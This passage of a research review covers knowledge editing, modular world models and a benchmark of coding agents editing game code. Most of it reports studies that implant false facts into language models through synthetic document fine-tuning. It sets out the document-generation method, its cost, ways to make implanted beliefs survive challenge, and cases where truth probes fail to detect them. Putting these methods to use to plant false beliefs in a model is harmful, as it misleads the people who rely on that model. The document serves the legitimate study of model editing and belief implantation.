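| Co-LMLM, supported claims in biographies | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |
| Co-LMLM, completing factual statements | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| Co-LMLM, questions about obscure entities | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |

The models clearly depend on the database, but their weights still support many correct answers. Some of these may be good guesses. In one test item, the model has to complete a sentence saying that Jaideep Sahni is an Indian "actor", which it could do without knowing anything about him. Other answers are probably memorised, since ordinary training applies to any fact left unmarked. In a check of the Co-LMLM annotations, the annotating models missed 19 of 723 facts. Some of the paired questions also revealed facts that appeared later in the text.

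Knowledge left in Co-LMLM's weights matters most when the search fails. If the model finds no sufficiently similar entry, it continues from its weights, so an old fact could reappear even after someone has corrected the database. The model got 45 of 100 sampled PopQA questions wrong. It retrieved the wrong text in 32 of these cases and didn't look up the right thing in 12. It retrieved the right answer but failed to use it in only one case, so an edited entry should usually affect the answer once the model finds it. Forcing a lookup before every answer corrected 101 of the 1,399 answers in the full test but made 63 others wrong.

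Researchers could use MQuAKE to test propagation directly. They could change one record in each chain, then ask the chained question with and without the derived facts in the database. If the model did much better without them, the derived facts would be blocking the edits. If it did badly both times, it would need more training in making one lookup after another.

### Separate rules for separate interactions

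In robotics and control, a world model usually predicts how an environment will change so that an agent can plan ahead. Making such a model modular therefore means separating rules of behaviour as well as facts. *Compete and Compose* (Lei, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) introduces COMET, a model that learns a set of small networks called mechanisms. Each mechanism m takes the states of two objects, zᵢ and zⱼ, and predicts the change Δzᵢ in the first. In the experiments, COMET made predictions from observations but took no actions.

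During training, every mechanism makes a prediction with every possible second object, and only the best prediction counts:

L = Σᵢ minₘ,ⱼ ‖zᵢ + Δzᵢ(m, j) − zᵢ′‖

Here zᵢ′ is the object's actual next state. Suppose a particle moves from position 2 to position 3 because another particle repels it. One mechanism predicts 2.9 and another predicts 2.4. Training adjusts only the first, which is closer, making it a little better at repulsion and more likely to win the next similar case. Over time each mechanism tends to specialise. Sometimes one mechanism wins almost every case, so Lei and colleagues first trained them all equally, then chose winners over several time steps.

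To adapt to a new environment, COMET keeps the mechanisms fixed and trains a classifier to choose among them. In one type of traffic simulation, blue cars don't have to stop at red lights. COMET can reuse what it learned about how cars stop, and only has to learn which cars stop and when. In the particle and traffic simulations, it needed less data than a monolithic model, which learns all the dynamics in one network and had to be fine-tuned as a whole. With enough data, the two models did about equally well. In a hockey simulation the monolithic model did better, probably because COMET models only two objects at a time and a player's next move depends on what is happening across the whole rink.

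This is similar to changing one link in a factored store, because the choice of rule changes while the rule itself stays the same. But Lei and colleagues didn't report whether an adapted model could still predict the old environments. COMET also can't change a mechanism at this stage, so it can't correct a rule it learned wrongly. And it needs recordings of the new environment, whereas a knowledge editor usually starts from a single statement.

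### Less forgetting, but no more reuse

In *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (Zhou, Watson and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm learns two or three simple tasks in sequence and then one that combines them. In one sequence, it learns to move a cube, then to open a drawer, and finally to open the drawer and put the cube inside. The benchmark measures how much performance on earlier tasks falls (forgetting) and how much faster the robot learns the last task than it would from scratch (reuse).

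Zhou and colleagues' modular model, PWM, combines the outputs of several small networks called experts. Each new task adds three experts and freezes the old ones, and a router learns how much weight to give each expert. They compared PWM with TD-MPC2, a similar model with a single dynamics network. PWM almost eliminated forgetting, which averaged 3.9 over six sequences, compared with 35.0 for TD-MPC2 with ordinary fine-tuning. Reuse was about the same, at 36.2 for PWM and 38.1 for TD-MPC2, so modularity didn't help the robot learn the combined task faster.

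Even this result depended on the encoder, the part that turns camera images into an internal state. The researchers had trained it on demonstrations of every task and then frozen it for both models. When the models had to learn their encoders while learning the tasks, PWM did no better than TD-MPC2. Freezing an expert helps little if a shared encoder keeps changing the expert's input. Similarly, one edit to a shared layer in the ring network damaged all three rings.

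The way a model represents a scene may matter as much as modularity. DreamerV3, another monolithic model, consistently forgot less than TD-MPC2 when both learned their own encoders. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to DreamerV3's training, which requires it to reconstruct the whole scene, not only the details the current task needs.

PWM reused some of its old parts. In a sequence of tasks about moving cubes between coloured bins, the old experts alone performed almost as well as the full model on the final task. The new experts alone did poorly in every sequence tested. But the router sets one fixed mixture for a whole task, so it can't shift from the drawer experts to the cube experts partway through.

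Freezing old experts also conflicts with one purpose of editing. If an expert has learned something wrong about how the gripper holds objects, correcting it should improve every task that uses that expert. PWM prevents this because it never changes old experts. A useful experiment would change the gripper, retrain only the relevant experts, and check which tasks improve and which get worse.

### Editing the code of a game

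Program code makes a world's structure about as explicit as it can be, because an editor can read every rule, change it and run the result. In *World Editing*, Ku, Law and colleagues (2026) tested AI coding agents on 110 changes to the games Minecraft and Terraria. Each agent received a request and a list of requirements, and had an hour to modify the game. Automatic tests that the agents couldn't see then checked how the modified game behaved.

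The requests had four levels. At the first, an agent changes a property, such as a weapon's damage. At the second, it adds an entity, such as a monster. At the third, it changes rules, for example by letting players dash through the air, and at the fourth, it changes a whole system, such as the economy. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which an agent met every requirement.

| Agent | Property | Entity | Rule | System | All |
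|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.3 | 86.2 | 81.5 | 48.1 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.6 | 72.4 | 66.7 | 55.6 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.6 | 58.6 | 44.4 | 63.0 | 64.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 88.9 | 65.5 | 51.9 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.8 | 55.2 | 37.0 | 59.3 | 57.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 92.6 | 62.1 | 25.9 | 11.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.1 | 24.1 | 18.5 | 11.1 | 31.8 |

These models came out between May and August 2026, and newer ones may well do better. Every agent did best on property changes overall, but the depth of a change is only a rough guide to its difficulty. In Terraria, Gemini completed 85 percent of the system changes and 77 percent of the property changes. In Minecraft, its success fell from 79 percent on properties to 36 percent on systems. System tasks had about 16 requirements each in Minecraft and 10 in Terraria, which may explain part of the difference.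 When Ku and colleagues compared tasks with similar numbers of requirements, the deeper changes were still generally harder.

Each agent tried each task only once, and each level had fewer than 30 tasks, so small differences mean little. When Ku and colleagues removed Luna's general guides to modifying the games, its success rate on systems tasks fell from 63 to 33 percent, but its success rate on rules tasks rose from 44 to 59 percent.

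### Finding every part

Explicit structure alone does not make editing reliable. Sol, Luna and Opus read the game's source code in at least 91 percent of their runs, so they could inspect the parts they had to change, but they still failed many of the deeper tasks. In 272 of 320 unsuccessful attempts, the modified game built and loaded correctly but behaved wrongly. At the system level, 43 percent of these behavioural failures were problems in how new content worked with existing systems or in how players progressed through the game.

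Failed attempts usually still met most of a task's requirements. On system changes, Sol met 88.8 percent of the requirements but completed 48.1 percent of the tasks. A typical system task has 15 requirements, so Sol would have completed only about 17 percent of the tasks if its mistakes were independent. Its mistakes must therefore cluster in some tasks, perhaps because one missing or badly connected part breaks several behaviours at once.

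Several agents organised their files by an outdated convention, so the game never registered content that was otherwise plausible. These failures resemble storing a database record under a name that no query uses.

Unlike ordinary knowledge edits, many of these tasks require a new feature, so an agent can find all the relevant code and still fail because it writes the feature incorrectly. The property tasks are closest to changing one fact. As with the flat and factored stores, their difficulty depends on whether the code keeps a weapon's damage in one place or in several. The benchmark doesn't compare these two cases, although doing so would separate the difficulty of finding all the code that must change from the difficulty of writing new code.

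Ku and colleagues found few side effects where they checked for them. Depending on the agent, 97 to 100 percent of the checks on unrelated properties passed. But these checks covered only 30 of the 110 tasks, mostly at the property level, so they are weak evidence of what a change to a whole system might break.

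## Training on many documents: propagation without a targeted edit

Most of the editors described so far change a chosen part of the network. Synthetic document fine-tuning instead trains a model on thousands of invented articles, textbooks and reports that treat a new claim as true, without choosing where to make the change. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that models trained this way used false claims in tasks only indirectly related to them, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. A new claim can therefore affect other answers without a precise edit to a separable part of the network. It is less clear whether the models work out the claim's consequences or repeat what the documents say about them.

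### A world where the claim is true

Slocum and colleagues used 24 false facts, grouped by how plausible a model would find them.

| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of the distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
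| After the model's training data ends | 5 | The government quickly crushed the uprising against Assad in December 2024 |

For each fact, the researchers wrote a "universe context", a description of a world where the fact is true, with background, evidence and some implications. In one of these worlds, professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla. The description can specify consequences that the fact alone doesn't determine, such as whether a different law of gravity changes the length of the year.

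A language model then planned, wrote and revised 40,000 varied documents set in that world. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on them, one false fact at a time. They compared this with prompting, using the most effective of 20 persuasive sets of instructions they had written.

They also had to adapt AlphaEdit, which replaces one object with another for a given subject and can't take a whole narrative as input. They split each description into single-sentence claims and had a language model put each claim into AlphaEdit's format. This often worked badly. For example, a claim about the margin of the Kansas vote makes no sense without context, but adding context blurs the internal state that AlphaEdit uses as its key. Writing more versions of each claim didn't help. These results are therefore weak evidence about how well AlphaEdit makes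 the single-fact edits it was designed for.

### From an oven to a maintenance budget

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They measured whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether the fact survives a challenge, and whether the model's internal state represents it as true.

The cake example shows how the model was tested on related tasks. In a downstream task, the model writes code for a smart oven and can include the wrong temperature. A causal implication question is about heat-related safety rules in a commercial bakery. For a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from guessed quantities, the model works out a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Hotter ovens may wear out sooner, so the budget depends on the baking temperature even though the temperature isn't in the question.

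The table summarises how strongly each method made the model favour the false facts.

| Method | Related tasks | Under challenge | Standard truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | High for most facts | Much lower | High, except for the most egregious facts |
| AlphaEdit | Low | Low | Low |
| Document training | High for most facts | High for most facts, weaker for egregious ones | High, except for the most egregious facts |

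Another language model judged the answers to the Fermi questions. It counted an answer as consistent with the false fact only if the answer contained a specific false detail, such as 450°F. A larger budget alone did not count. The scoring also left out ambiguous answers, so if 30 of 100 answers used 450°F, 10 used 350°F and 60 mentioned neither, the score would be 75 percent. The test therefore measures whether the model brings up the false fact during a calculation, but doesn't check whether the final estimate would be right if that fact were true.

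In one published example, the false fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices based on the Fibonacci sequence, and the models were asked to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The document-trained model estimated $66 million and the prompted model $23 million, although both used the false fact. The AlphaEdit model didn't use it and estimated $23.4 million. The $66 million estimate was higher mostly because that model assumed 68 students per programme instead of 20 or 25, and it is hard to say whether the false fact caused that.

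### Arguing with the model

To challenge the false claim, Slocum and colleagues told each model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, but document-trained models usually kept asserting it. After the warning about its training, for example, the document-trained model still said that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52 to 48 percent, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models correctly said that voters had rejected it.

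Extra reasoning made little difference. In a test with six facts, Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, wrote up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning but changed its answer while reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases.

Egregiously false facts were more fragile. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Across the 24 facts, the probability the unedited model assigned to the false answer explained about 60 percent of the variation in success on most tests. For knowledge editing, this means a correction is hardest to make when the model already gives the wrong answer a high probability.

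Even for plausible facts, belief in the false account fell substantially when a simulated web search returned the true one. But the unedited model was similarly likely to accept a false account from a search, so the drop may reflect how much models rely on search results, as in the tests by Gu and colleagues.

### Does the model represent the claim as true?

The standard truth probe learned to separate true from false statements on ordinary topics. After the model was prompted or trained on documents, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false.

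For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on documents about 20 false facts and 20 true ones. They then trained a probe to find a single direction that separated true from false statements across these facts and 20 others the model already knew, each time testing it on a fact left out of the probe's training. The probe identified most of the false facts, but it missed all the false events dated after the model's original training data and three of the five dated before.

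The facts that passed this test were therefore among the easiest to implant. The model usually has no stored answer to replace when a claim concerns a later event, and the unedited model already treated many of these claims as plausible. The failures are also hard to interpret, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. The probe may have detected this style rather than disbelief.

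### Stated consequences or computed ones

The good results on related tasks have two obvious explanations. The documents may state many of the consequences, so that training stores each one separately, much as ChainEdit writes consequences into a model as further edits. For instance, some of the 40,000 documents on baking may discuss kitchen safety at 450°F. Alternatively, the documents may change a representation of baking that the model uses whenever the subject comes up, which would let the model answer questions that no document covers.

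Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training texts at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts had generated them. At one extreme, every text was a paraphrase of the same universe context. More variety made little difference to direct questions but greatly improved performance on related tasks. They conclude that variety forces the model to integrate the fact with its other knowledge. However, varied documents also cover more topics and probably state more of the fact's consequences, which could also explain the improvement.

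The published answers contain a good deal of repetition. When asked whether finance students should study psychology, the model trained on the Fibonacci claim said they should. It cited an invented researcher, a brain-scan study, an analysis of 14 million trades and a hedge fund's 23 percent improvement in accuracy, all from the universe context. The context doesn't mention university courses, so the model applied the story to a new question, unless some of the other documents covered them.

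A third explanation is that the model recalls the false fact and then reasons from its own text. All three kinds of related task allow long answers, so a model can write "cakes bake at 450°F" and use that sentence in the rest of its calculation. Success on the bakery budget therefore doesn't show that document training would help a model answer two-step questions without writing out the steps.

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* comes closer to testing unstated consequences. It used document training on two smaller Llama 3 models, then used a truth probe to measure the probability that each model gave to statements that the false fact makes more likely. The set excluded restatements of the fact. For example, if astronomers discovered a dwarf planet in 2024, schools are more likely to have updated their science lessons in 2025. The table shows the average change in probability.

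| Implanted fact | 3B model, fact itself | 3B model, related statements | 8B model, fact itself | 8B model, related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False baking instructions | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Arithmetic varies by location | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

The smaller model's probabilities for related statements moved in the expected direction every time, but its probabilities for unrelated statements also changed. The larger model's probabilities for unrelated statements were more stable, but only one of the three facts carried over to related statements. Its failure with the baking instructions may partly reflect an incomplete edit, since the probability of the false fact rose only from 0.09 to 0.47. Both models already gave the false fact about the dwarf planet a high probability, which left little room for change.

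This is some evidence that document training can affect beliefs beyond the target. But each set had only 20 statements, none of them strictly entailed, and nobody checked whether the training documents had stated them. A stricter experiment would remove every document that mentions, say, oven wear or kitchen safety, and then ask the model about those topics. Slocum and colleagues report no such experiment.

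Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly 1,000 facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt. They then put a new false fact in the prompt. On causal questions and Fermi estimates, the model used most kinds of new fact nearly as often as a model trained on 10,000 documents about that fact alone. The first model had read no documents about the new facts, so it must have worked out how to use them. But the fact was in the prompt, so this doesn't show that a model can do the same with a fact stored only in its weights.

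### Eighty dollars per fact

A set of 40,000 documents contains about 20 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 per fact to generate these documents with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and estimated that a cheaper model would cost $16. Training costs extra. AlphaEdit needs only one short statement per fact.

Fewer documents may be enough for plausible facts, since belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Using more varied documents increased belief in egregious facts. When Slocum and colleagues cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 but kept the amount of training the same, belief in an invented programming custom fell from 80 to 50 percent.

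The change to the weights can be simple. Rank-one updates, the kind ROME makes, also implanted the facts well when the model went through the documents ten times instead of once. The two methods are not equivalent, because ROME changes a single matrix while this sort of fine-tuning usually changes many. But the result suggests that the success of document training depends more on what the updates are trained on than on how complex they are.

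### Facts that turn up where they don't belong

Document training can make a model bring up the new fact too often. One model had learned a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, it mentioned the drug. Slocum and colleagues reduced this problem by adding web pages to the training data and by starting each synthetic document with a marker that the model didn't have to predict. The model then learned to associate the topic with the marker instead of raising it everywhere. It still mentioned the implanted topics somewhat more often than the original model did.

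Sutradhar and Roger found a subtler kind of damage. They asked 25 models, each trained on documents about one false fact, whether various things were real or fictional. Some were invented for the test, such as a mineral called orrenite. On average, the models gave the invented things a 34.3 percent probability of being real, up from 0.8 percent before training. Their confidence in real things hardly changed, and neither did their scores on three general benchmarks, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. These models were apparently trained without the web pages that Slocum and colleagues added, and including such pages might have reduced the damage.

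*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* found a similar pattern using a truth probe. In the 8B model, the gap between the average probabilities for plainly true and plainly false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on false documents. Training on ordinary conversations left the gap almost unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so some of the drop may come from the unusual style of the text rather than its falsehood. None of these tests measured AlphaEdit's side effects on the same facts, so they can't show how much precision is lost when document training makes the model use the new fact more widely.
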